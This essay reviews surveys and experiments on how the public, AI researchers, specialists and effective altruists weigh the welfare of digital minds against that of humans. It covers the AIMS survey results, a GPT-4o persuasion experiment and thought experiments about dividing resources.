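A better test of reflection would ask people to justify their ranking, show them cases where that justification doesn't support it, and then let them reconsider. For example, someone who says that humans matter more because they are intelligent would have to decide whether a chimpanzee more intelligent than a human would matter more. Caviola and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that most people might reject the idea that humans are superior just for being human if they noticed they were relying on it. People might be more willing to stand by loyalty to their own species, because they can state it openly and accept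 that other species may favor their own members too.

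## How much weight people say digital minds deserve

Animals are an imperfect stand-in for digital minds, but several teams have asked people about digital minds directly. They surveyed the American public, AI researchers, specialists on digital minds, and effective altruists, who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good they can. These groups are listed roughly from least to most likely to have encountered the arguments about super-beneficiaries and the moral status of machines. If the arguments persuade people who think about them, support for digital minds should increase in the same order.

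### The American public

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, surveyed 3,500 US adults for its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 71% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs, meaning AIs that can have good and bad experiences, would deserve respect, but only 38% supported giving them legal rights.

Neither answer comes close to the 100-unit verdict. People can treat a digital assistant with respect without giving anything up. They could have to give up more to grant it legal rights, but a right not to be tortured would take much less from humans than a right to half the electricity supply, and the 38% may have had only modest rights in mind.

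The main 2023 wave, which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, had 1,169 respondents. They cared less about the welfare of sentient AIs than about animals or the environment. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, found the same order when they asked 1,061 US adults how much the law should protect nine groups, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as possible). They also asked which groups include at least some "persons", and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. These are the results for seven of the nine:

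| | Desired protection | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in one's own country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Humans in other countries | 67.8 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Humans more than 100 years from now | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

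The questionnaire described sentient AI as capable of feeling pleasure and pain, and told people to assume that it exists. Doubts about whether machines can feel shouldn't explain its low ratings, although some participants may have kept those doubts. The environment ranked second, above sentient AI, even though rivers and trees can't feel. People may want to protect rivers because humans and animals depend on them, but the capacity to feel isn't enough to put a being near the top of the list.

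Participants rated each group separately and could have given all nine a 100, so they didn't have to rate humans lower to rate AI higher. A rating of 50 therefore doesn't mean that they give an AI about half the moral weight of a fellow citizen. The rating is still about twice the protection they thought sentient AI had at the time (24 out of 100), which suggests that many would welcome some improvement.

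The latest published AIMS figures appear to be from November and December 2024, when 1,099 people took part. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of them believed sentient AIs already existed and another 38% weren't sure. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 but doesn't give the results.

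### Caring about minds and not wanting to create them

Most AIMS respondents who had an opinion supported banning the development of sentient AI: 58% in 2021, 62% in the main 2023 wave and 66% in 2024. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports 69% support in a supplementary survey conducted between May and July 2023.

Many people must want a ban and also care about the minds it would prevent. If 71% of people think sentient AIs would deserve respect and 62% want to ban their development, at least 71 + 62 − 100 = 33% hold both views. The true minimum could be a little different, because not everyone had an opinion on both questions. The 62% who want a ban and the 38% who support legal rights could be entirely different people, because those percentages add up to only 100.

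People can consistently care about sentient AIs and want to ban their creation, just as a dog lover may want to stop breeders from producing pugs that can hardly breathe. Pauketat and colleagues count caution about creating sentient AI as a form of moral consideration, since it could spare such AIs from harm. But fear may also lead people to support a ban. Respondents felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and in the 2021 data, people who were more cautious about AI development tended to be less concerned for future sentient AIs. Much of the support for a ban therefore probably comes from a desire to protect humans.

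The prediction about idealized humans assumes that they will divide the 100 units between humans and digital minds. But if they also control whether digital minds exist, they could decide not to create any, and humans would keep everything. For an impartial welfarist who wants the largest total, this would be a terrible outcome, with 100 units of well-being in the world instead of 100,000. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody would have lost anything, because the digital minds would never have existed.

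A ban can also appeal to people who don't hold the strict view. Suppose that creating digital minds has a 90% chance of adding 100,000 units of well-being and a 10% chance of adding 100,000 units of suffering. An impartial welfarist who maximizes expects a net gain of

0.9 × 100,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = 80,000

and goes ahead. But some people think we have strong reasons not to create miserable beings and no comparable reason to create happy ones. They count only the expected 10,000 units of suffering, and so they would rather create nobody.

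Full information would remove some of the motives for a ban. Idealized humans would know whether a given design was dangerous and whether it would suffer, so fear and caution would count for less than they do now. But more information about AI wouldn't change the belief that nobody loses by never existing, because that belief isn't a factual mistake.

### AI researchers

AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, though not necessarily more about ethics. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults the same questions (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined "subjective experience" as the ability to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view, as a person does when seeing a colour or being in pain.

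Researchers and the public had similar expectations about when AI systems would have subjective experience. The survey asked some respondents how likely this was by particular dates. Among them, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that such systems already existed, a 25% chance that they would by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Other respondents gave dates for particular probabilities, and researchers and the public both chose 2050 for a 50% chance. These respondents couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier. In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, compared with 25% for the public.

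Both the researchers and the public expected such systems, but they supported protecting the systems' welfare much less than protecting animals or the environment. Their support was closer to that for protecting businesses. Both groups were divided on whether to protect the systems' welfare for its own sake, and the researchers were no more supportive than the public.

The questions about "computing rights" were the closest to the subject of the 100 units, because these rights include access to energy, maintenance and opportunities for self-development. Among the public, 49% thought AI systems with subjective experience should have these rights, compared with 35% of researchers. Computing rights were among the least popular proposals, along with civil and political rights such as voting. Large majorities in both groups thought the systems should have responsibilities, such as behaving honestly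 and being accountable for their actions.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. This doesn't fit well with maximizing expected well-being. Suppose a human would turn a unit of resources into one unit of well-being, and there is a 10% chance that an AI system can turn it into 1,000. The expected gain from giving the unit to the system is 100 times larger, so a maximizer would give the system a lot of consideration at confidence levels far below 65%. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of the confidence they would want before changing the law, but the answers suggest that most people don't multiply small probabilities by large gains when deciding who matters.

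AI researchers were much less likely than the public to oppose building such systems. Among researchers, 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build them and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. This difference may have little to do with how much the two groups value digital minds, because AI researchers have professional reasons to dislike limits on what they can build. Researchers were also less likely to think that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous to humanity (46%, compared with 59% of the public).

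The public's answers cast some doubt on the AIMS figures. Only 31% favoured a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% opposed one. Excluding the undecided raises support to 43% (31/72), still far below the 66% in AIMS. Timing can't explain the gap, since this survey took place between two AIMS waves that both found majorities for a ban. Americans' support for a ban seems to depend a lot on the question's wording, perhaps because "sentient AI" sounds more alarming than "AI systems with subjective experience".

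### Specialists on digital minds

People who work on digital minds have presumably heard most of the arguments. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle. Their median forecasts were otherwise surprisingly close to those of AI researchers and the public:

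| | Public | AI researchers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that they exist already | 5% (2024) | 1% (2024) | 4.5% (by 2025) |
| Chance that they exist by the 2030s | 30% (by 2034) | 25% (by 2034) | 40% (by 2040) |
| Year by which they are 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance that they exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% | 65% |

Caviola and Saad told the specialists to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so a computer with only faint experience would count in the first two columns but not in the third. The specialists may therefore take digital minds more seriously than the table suggests. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

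Most of the specialists doubted that super-beneficiaries would account for much of digital minds' welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. This is only limited evidence against the prediction, because the survey defined the term more narrowly than Shulman and Bostrom do. In the survey, a super-beneficiary was a single mind with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Shulman and Bostrom also count a digital mind with a human's capacity for welfare if it can live on a thousandth of the resources.

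The specialists did expect digital minds to become numerous. Their median estimate was that within five years of the first one, digital minds would collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. If those minds were cheap enough to run, the 100-unit case could arise without any one mind being much happier than a human. The ten-year limit also makes the doubt about super-beneficiaries less important, since idealized humans would be deciding about a much longer future.

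A mind can have the capacity for welfare and still have a bad life. The specialists disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly toward good. Some thought developers would design digital minds to be happy, while others expected developers to neglect their welfare or cause suffering during training. The figure of 1,000 units per unit of resources assumes that the optimists are right. If digital minds suffer instead, giving them more resources would produce more suffering.

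All these answers are forecasts, so they tell us very little about the specialists' values. A specialist can be certain that billions of digital minds are coming and still think that humans should come first. The specialists predicted that within a decade of the first digital mind, the public would moderately support basic protections from harm but mostly oppose full civil rights. That prediction doesn't show which protections or rights the specialists would support themselves.

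Respondents did make one value judgment, on whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Their answers were mixed but leaned slightly toward good. Supporters wanted time to prepare, and opponents worried that a delay would mean creating digital minds later, when more was at stake. So many people who take digital minds unusually seriously would still rather wait before creating them. This isn't evidence against impartial welfarism, because someone who wanted as much well-being as possible over millions of years could accept a 15-year delay if it made a good outcome even slightly more likely.

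### Effective altruists

We would expect impartial welfarism to be most common among effective altruists. Many of them give to help strangers abroad or farm animals because they think their money does more good that way, and they have discussed digital minds on their online forums for years. The community's regular EA Survey includes a question about whether most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings.

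In 2022, 27% of respondents agreed and 43% disagreed, according to Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, whose results come from about 3,000 people. More recent figures appear in a comment by one of the people behind the survey, posted under the essay *A reflection on the posts I have written*:

| | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2022 | 27% | 43% |
| All respondents, later survey | 22.2% | 47% |
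| Most engaged with effective altruism, later survey | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| Rate AI risks as the top priority, later survey | 36.6% | 29.6% |

The comment doesn't give a year for the later figures, but they almost certainly come from the 2024 survey, which had about 1,850 respondents. They are hard to reconcile with Ballan's summary in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which reports a modest increase in agreement between 2022 and 2024. The comment's figures may be preliminary or based on a different way of counting the answers. By either account, the change was small and most effective altruists didn't endorse the statement, and even among the most engaged only a third did.

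It takes surprisingly little to agree with this statement if one reasons in expected values. Suppose there is a probability *p* that digital minds will exist and have good lives, and that in this case their total well-being will be *W* times that of all biological beings. If there is otherwise no digital well-being, and biological beings do equally well either way, most expected value comes from digital minds whenever

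*p* × *W* > 1

If *W* is 1,000, a probability of 1% gives 10, which is more than enough. The 47% who disagreed must therefore have thought the probability was tiny or the numbers modest, expected digital minds to suffer as much as they flourish, or not accepted this way of adding up value. Only the last is a rejection of impartial welfarism or maximizing.

Some evidence suggests that people's views on digital minds depend partly on their attitudes to maximizing expected value. In the 2022 survey, people who agreed with the statement about digital minds were also more likely to say that the very long-term future matters most, to be comfortable with interventions that have a low chance of a high impact, and to endorse rough risk neutrality. The correlations among these four views ranged from 0.21 to 0.47. But only 37% of respondents endorsed risk neutrality and 41% rejected it, so many effective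 altruists are reluctant to maximize expected value even when no digital minds are involved.

Agreeing with the statement also doesn't commit anyone to the 100-unit verdict. An effective altruist could think that most future value will come from digital minds and still refuse to take what living people need. Space has enough energy for both digital minds and living people, and the statement doesn't mention a conflict between them.

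The comments under the essay show how some people respond when they do consider such a conflict. The essay argues that putting the human species first is probably a bias, says this follows from ordinary utilitarian principles, and predicts that the view will stay unpopular among effective altruists for a long time. One reader granted that classical utilitarianism may imply that human extinction would be fine if it led to higher utility, but took this as a reason to reject the theory. Another thought that killing humans would be worse than frustrating the goals of beings who might never exist, because humans already have goals. A third expected most future well-being to come from "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible, rather than from humans or AIs, and suggested waiting until we understand consciousness better.

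The author didn't defend the 100-unit verdict either. In reply, they called the death of all humans a devastating tragedy, but said it wouldn't destroy all future value if an AI civilization carried on. A few comments can't show what most effective altruists think. But the first reader's response illustrates how people who see where a theory leads can give up the theory instead of accepting the conclusion. Being better informed or thinking more clearly doesn't rule this out.

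### Exposure and selection

Support doesn't grow steadily with exposure to the arguments. AI researchers were less willing than the public to give digital minds computing rights, and the specialists mostly answered factual questions. The best evidence that exposure has an effect comes from effective altruism, where the most engaged members were more likely to agree that digital minds will account for most future value. In 2022, Elsey and Moss still found this link after controlling for age, gender and several other differences.

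But engagement isn't the same as reflection, and people choose how engaged to be. Some may drift away from the community because they find talk of digital minds absurd, while others may take a job there because the topic excites them. In a follow-up survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, most said they were drawn to effective altruism more by its philosophical ideas than by the particular causes it supports. If people join because they already like these ideas, the ideas will be popular among members even if nobody has changed their mind since joining. Engaged members also spend more time with each other, so some may have adopted the view because their friends hold it.

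Gender differences also suggest that agreement with the statement doesn't simply reflect wider moral concern. Men were more likely to agree that most future value lies in digital minds, but they were less likely to think that ants can feel and gave animal welfare a lower priority. If reflection had made people more impartial toward all kinds of minds, we would expect those who value digital minds more to show more concern for animals too. An interest in technology, or a liking for arguments about very large numbers, would explain the pattern at least as well.

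The 2024 AIMS wave shows that comparisons between groups can be misleading. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questions to a nationally representative sample and to 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. The Prolific group knew much more about AI: 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, and 32% had read a book about AI ethics or moral status, compared with 15%. Yet the Prolific group showed less moral concern for AIs, averaging 2.5 on the survey's scale, compared with 2.9 for the national sample.

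It would be natural to conclude that learning about AI makes people care less about it. But individuals who had read or watched more about AI tended to show more concern, not less. Some other difference between the samples must have outweighed this, and Pauketat and colleagues couldn't find out what it was. Age, politics, income, familiarity with AI and the other characteristics they measured explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. Effective altruists, specialists and AI researchers probably differ from the public in even more ways than Prolific users do, and nobody has measured most of them. (Martínez and Winter also recruited their participants on Prolific, so their results may understate the public's support for sentient AI.)

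Changes over time would be better evidence, and so far there is little sign of any among effective altruists. The 2022 survey ran in November and December, just as ChatGPT was becoming popular. Over the next two years, AI became a far more common topic, and the community had many more chances to discuss digital minds. Ballan reports that average agreement with this and similar ideas hardly changed. However, different people may have answered each time, so newcomers who doubted the importance of digital minds could have hidden a shift among existing members. To find out, the organisers would have to survey the same members each year, preferably starting before they had heard the arguments.

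## Experiments that argue for digital minds or set them against humans

In 2024, researchers ran a randomized experiment with 400 Americans to test whether the arguments for digital minds change people's views, which surveys can't show. An AI model made the arguments.

### Four rounds with GPT-4o

The participants first read about "digital humans", future computer simulations that reproduce a person's body and brain in exact detail. They read that digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. They then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on intelligence, capacity to suffer and how bad it would be to harm one, using a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 meant the same as for a typical human.

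The researchers then randomly split the participants into two groups. In one group, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, argued that harming a digital human is as wrong as harming a biological one. In the other, it argued the same about chimpanzees. Each conversation had four rounds, in which participants could ask questions and object. Afterwards, they saw their original ratings and could change them.

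| | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans: how bad to harm | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| Digital humans: capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| Digital humans: intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 0.30 |
| Chimpanzees: how bad to harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzees: capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| Chimpanzees: intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 0.37 |

Even after the conversation with GPT-4o, people rated harm to a digital human 27 points below the starting rating for chimpanzees. The conversation raised the rating for digital humans by 12.5 points, closing 22% of their 55.6-point gap with full equality. It closed 23% of a much smaller gap for chimpanzees, so the larger increase for digital humans may only mean that their ratings had more room to rise.

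The effect size of 0.59 also makes the shift look bigger than it was. The shift of 12.5 points is only about a third of a standard deviation in ratings of harm to digital humans. The researchers compared changes in ratings between the two groups, and these changes probably varied less than the ratings themselves, which would explain the larger effect size.

The shift from 44 to 57 may not matter for the prediction. Read as a moral weight of 0.44, the average starting rating is already 440 times the weight at which a maximizer in the simple 100-unit case would give digital minds everything, so the average participant could have reached that verdict before GPT-4o wrote anything. A rating of how bad it is to harm someone isn't quite a moral weight, though, and the average includes some people who gave digital humans a zero. Still, if most people reject the 100-unit verdict, the ratings suggest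 that they object mainly to maximizing.

### Doubt about feelings or bias against machines

The researchers think people value digital humans so little mainly because they doubt that digital humans can feel, rather than because of bias against digital beings as such. If so, current attitudes are a poor guide to the views of idealized humans, who would know which minds can feel. Participants did seem to reject what the text had told them, since they rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at only 54 out of 100. Ratings of harm also rose by 0.65 points for each extra point in rated capacity to suffer, after the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence and a few other differences.

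This link explains only about half of the difference between digital humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees scored 33.6 points higher on capacity to suffer, which predicts a lead of about 22 points on harm. Digital humans' higher intelligence ratings should have reduced that lead to about 20 points, but it was 39.5. A single slider measures beliefs about suffering only roughly, which could make those beliefs look less important than they are. Bias against digital beings could also explain some of the remaining difference.

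The researchers also estimated how much of the conversation's effect came from changed beliefs about suffering. They reported 0.60 points for digital humans and 5.92 for chimpanzees. But ratings of harm to chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points in total, so the two figures appear to be swapped. Changed beliefs about suffering account for nearly half of the shift for digital humans if the figures are swapped, and about a twentieth if they are correct as published.

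The two explanations may be hard to separate, because the fact that something is a machine may be why people doubt it can feel. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six experiments in which people treated robots differently from humans even when the two were indistinguishable. Participants thought the robots lacked consciousness and a soul because they weren't biological. People accept a claim to be conscious from a biological organism but not from a silicon robot.

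*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports how strong this doubt is. Participants imagined meeting "Emma", a warm and slightly shy colleague, and then learning that she was an AI. They rated the extent to which Emma had real feelings, from 0 to 100. In PRISM's interview, Caviola gives rough results for the main experiment. Its more than 1,000 participants rated ChatGPT at around 10, Emma only slightly higher, an ant at around 45, and a chimpanzee not far below a human.

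Caviola and his colleagues then strengthened the case for Emma's feelings one step at a time, testing each step on a new group of people. They first added that all experts agreed Emma was conscious, then added a year of daily contact and a close emotional bond. Emma still scored below the ant, even when Emma's mind was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Adding a lifelike body brought Emma level with the ant. In the last version, Emma was a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons had replaced with chips one by one, and who reported feeling the same at every step. This Emma scored above the ant but closer to it than to the chimpanzee.

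These are averages, and people disagreed sharply about the more advanced versions, giving many very low and many very high ratings. Still, agreement among all experts had strikingly little effect. If people keep their doubts even when every expert disagrees with them, better evidence about digital minds may not be enough to change public attitudes.

A better test would compare a digital human with a biological being whose capacity to suffer is equally uncertain. Suppose participants read about a digital human and a flesh-and-blood alien, and learn that each has a 50% chance of being able to suffer. If they rate harm to each at 45, doubt about feelings explains the low concern for digital humans. If they rate the alien at 45 and the digital human at 20, something besides that doubt is lowering their concern for the digital human. Researchers would have to check that participants accepted the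 50% figure for both. An easier test would use only the participants who gave digital humans 100 for capacity to suffer, and see whether they also gave 100 for harm.

### Hearing only one side

GPT-4o had instructions to persuade participants, and it answered their objections with replies designed to overcome them. No participant heard an equally skilful case that digital humans matter less. The experiment therefore shows that people will move some way toward a conclusion when an advocate argues for it, which is also true of many false conclusions.

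The researchers think that a wish to give the expected answer, rather than persuasion, probably explains some or much of the shift. Participants saw their old ratings next to an invitation to change them, just after a long argument that those ratings were too low. The comparison with the other group does only a little to rule this out, because people in that group could also change their ratings of digital humans but had no reason to think anyone wanted them to. The researchers planned to question everyone again about a month later to see whether the changes lasted.

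Some evidence suggests that the arguments mattered. People changed their ratings more if they thought GPT-4o had understood them, been respectful, or made points they hadn't considered. After adjusting for how widely people's answers varied, believing that it had made new points was the best predictor of change, and believing that it had been respectful was the weakest. But people who had changed their minds may also have judged the conversation more favorably afterward.

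*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) suggests that attitudes to AI may be especially easy to change because many people haven't thought deeply about the subject. If so, the case against equality might sway people as easily as the case for it. Researchers could test this with four groups: one hears the case for equality, one hears the case against it, one hears both in random order, and one talks about something else.

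Suppose the case for equality moves the average rating from 44 to 57 and the case against moves it to 31. If people who hear both average 44, the arguments cancel out, and the original result came mostly from presenting only one side. If they average 55, the case for equality still persuades people who have heard the case against it, which would be much better evidence about where reflection leads. It would also help to let people choose which questions to pursue, since nobody picks the topics for people who reflect freely. Researchers would also need to test whether the order of the arguments matters, since the order of two dilemmas strongly affects even philosophers.

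### The AIs people least want to harm

Another experiment, with 1,163 Americans, compared AIs with each other. Each participant saw 13 pairs of AIs that varied on seven of 11 features, and chose which AI in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. These are the effects of having a feature "to a great extent" rather than "not at all", or of having a humanlike body rather than none:

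| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 points |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions in others | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |

Greater intelligence also raised an AI's chances by 8.4 points, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because every AI in the experiment was at least somewhat intelligent. AIs made for companionship did about 8 to 12 points better than AIs made for business, entertainment or scientific experiments.

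The list suggests that people would care less about the kind of super-beneficiary that needs the fewest resources. A program that runs on a server and experiences nothing but bliss has no body, helps nobody and may have no opinions about right and wrong. Expressing emotions was one of the two strongest features, and people probably take it as a sign of real feelings. But several of the other strong features make an AI pleasant or useful to humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as threatening and therefore care most about those with good intentions toward us. An AI that asked humans to hand over their resources might seem uncooperative.

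The experiment can't show how much anyone cares about AIs, because even someone who thinks it is never wrong to harm a machine had to choose one from each pair, and no pair included a human. The researchers described the AIs' behaviour rather than their experiences, partly because some people think AIs can't have experiences. So the experiment didn't test whether people would favour an AI that felt more pleasure than another.

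### Feelings and independence

Stories about AI often combine sentience and autonomy, and it matters which of them people respond to. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Other versions lacked one or both capacities.

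Participants then answered questions about AIs in general. Some were about moral consideration, such as whether AIs deserve respect and whether fairness applies to them. Others were about whether AIs might harm people and whether governments should ban advanced AI developments.

| Experiment | What varied | Moral consideration | Expected harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | Autonomy | Higher | Higher | No clear effect |
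| 2 (256 people) | Sentience | Higher on one of two measures | Higher | Higher |
| 3 (741 people) | Autonomy | Higher on one of two measures | Higher | No clear effect |
| | Sentience | Higher | No clear effect | Lower |
| 4 (1,451 people) | Autonomy | Higher | Higher | No clear effect |
| | Sentience | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Sentience and autonomy each modestly increased people's moral consideration. In the first two experiments, the differences were between about a third and two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Having both capacities added little to having one. Pauketat and colleagues combine all their measures and conclude that sentience has larger effects than autonomy, but much of that difference comes from how much of a mind people thought Corion had.

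Only autonomy consistently made people expect harm from AI, and in the largest experiment even that effect was tiny. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where the text didn't mention autonomy. People in that experiment who read that Corion could feel also rated its autonomy 37 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, so they may have feared the autonomy they inferred rather than the sentience. In the later experiments, where the text also said whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. But Pauketat and colleagues point out that they ran the third experiment after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI had changed.

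If this is right, people may be fairly comfortable with minds that feel a great deal but depend on humans. That would fit a world where humans keep control and share some electricity with happy digital minds. Under the 100-unit verdict, digital minds would get everything, including power over humans, so people's sympathy for them would have to compete with the fear that autonomy produces.

### Five cents a round

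None of these studies cost participants anything, but *Moral Concern for AI* describes one in which sparing an AI meant giving up a little money. In each of three rounds, 498 Americans could either "harm" GPT-4o for a bonus or refrain. It produced a vivid imitation of suffering if they harmed it and a message of gratitude if they refrained. On average, people chose harm in 1.4 of the three rounds. The bonus was five cents a round, according to Caviola in PRISM's interview, so they gave up about eight cents each.

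Most of them were nearly certain that the AI couldn't suffer, but they tended to say that harming it would still be wrong, or that they didn't want to be that kind of person. In another version, they learned that someone had written the AI's replies in advance, and they became completely willing to choose harm. They seem to have cared more about whether someone was responding to them than about anyone's well-being. An impartial welfarist who was sure the AI felt nothing would have taken the money, unless they thought the habit of cruelty might spread to people.

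People also chose harm more often when the bonus was larger, and their reluctance may depend on the AI begging for mercy. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either a human or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated less with it than with a human.

### Neighbours, ants and server farms

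Philosophers rather than psychologists have posed the starkest choices between humans and other minds. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reviews three recent books that urge more concern for animals and AI. It reports no experiment, and its exchange rates between humans and other minds follow from assumptions that readers can reject.

One assumption is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. Another is that an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for as much as

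10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ humans

which is more than a thousand times the number alive today. At that rate, a colony of ten million ants counts for as much as ten people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask whether we should then let a runaway trolley kill a neighbour to save such a colony. If every being that matters has an equal stake in life, as one of the books suggests might be true, even two ants would outweigh a human stranger.

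Their case about AI resembles the 100-unit verdict. In it, a moderate number of humans live modestly as janitors and maintenance workers on a planet covered with server farms, which have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs. The expected number of blissful AIs is a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. If each AI counts as much as a human, someone who maximizes expected well-being would accept this world, even though there is a 99% chance that the AIs would feel nothing.

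Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Many people say that humans outrank ants because we think, feel and create in more sophisticated ways. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that an AI could exceed us in all of these, and that it is suspiciously convenient to claim that the only threshold that matters is just below us. This argument should trouble anyone who relies on sophistication, but it has less force against people who favor humans out of loyalty to their own species. Most Americans in Caviola's experiments still put a human before a chimpanzee more intelligent than the human.

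Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that common principles threaten humanity's priority, but one is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather revise any principle that implies this. Two people are a tiny sample, but they are experts who worked through the same arguments together and still leaned in opposite directions. They also expect that panels of ordinary citizens, which one of the books recommends for such decisions, would mostly protect human interests. Researchers could test this guess about deliberation.

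### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction's central question, whether people would agree to give up human resources, power or survival so that happier digital minds could flourish.

A simple test would ask participants to divide the 100 units between humans and digital minds. Some would read that digital minds gain 10 times as much well-being from each unit as humans do, and others that they gain 1,000 times as much. In the version without diminishing returns, an impartial welfarist gives digital minds everything in both cases. In the version with diminishing returns, humans who hold *h* units gain 100/*h* from one more, so an impartial welfarist leaves humans 10 units if digital minds gain 10 from each unit, and 0.1 if digital minds gain 1,000. If participants kept 60 units for humans whatever the ratio, they probably wouldn't be adding up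 well-being at all.

The options given to participants should include Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humans keep 0.01% of a vastly richer world, because someone who accepts that may still reject human extinction. Some participants should read that the digital minds already exist, and others that nobody has created them yet. Everyone should answer before hearing the best arguments on both sides, after hearing them, and again some months later.

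The answers would still be hypothetical and would probably overstate people's generosity. Caviola expects that if recognizing AI sentience became expensive, policymakers, developers and consumers would all have a reason not to recognize it. In the 100-unit case, they could lose everything they have by recognizing it.

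## From ordinary reflection to idealized humans

Nobody can run an experiment on idealized humans. Students in the classroom experiments had about an hour of teaching, and most other experiments used a few puzzles or a paragraph of instructions. Any forecast of what people would want with full information and unlimited time extrapolates far beyond these results, and very different forecasts fit them equally well.

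### Three ways to extend one class

In the first Riverside experiment, 43% of the students who had discussed eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had discussed charity. Suppose, then, that one session raises agreement from 29% to 43%. At least three rules for what further sessions would do fit this result exactly:

- Constant gain: every session adds 14 points, until everyone agrees.
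- Constant share: every session persuades the same share of the students who are still unconvinced. The first persuaded 14 of the 71 in every hundred, or about 20%.
- Ceiling: agreement can't rise above 45%, and every session closes the same share of the remaining gap. The first closed 14 of the 16 points, or 87.5%.

After *n* sessions, the percentage who agree is

- constant gain: 29 + 14*n*, up to 100
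- constant share: 100 − 71 × (57/71)ⁿ
- ceiling: 45 − 16 × (1/8)ⁿ

| Sessions | Constant gain | Constant share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 57% | 54% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 76% | 45% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 45% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 45% |

The first two rules lead to unanimity, though the second takes much longer. Under the third, most students never agree, however long they study.

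The ceiling follows if students differ in how open they are to the argument. Suppose 16 of the 71 unconvinced students are open to it and the other 55 will never accept it. A session that persuades seven in eight of the open students adds 14 points the first time, less than two the second time, and almost nothing after that. Under the constant-share rule, all 71 are equally open. The actual pattern is probably between these two cases, because the students who are easiest to persuade tend to change their minds first.

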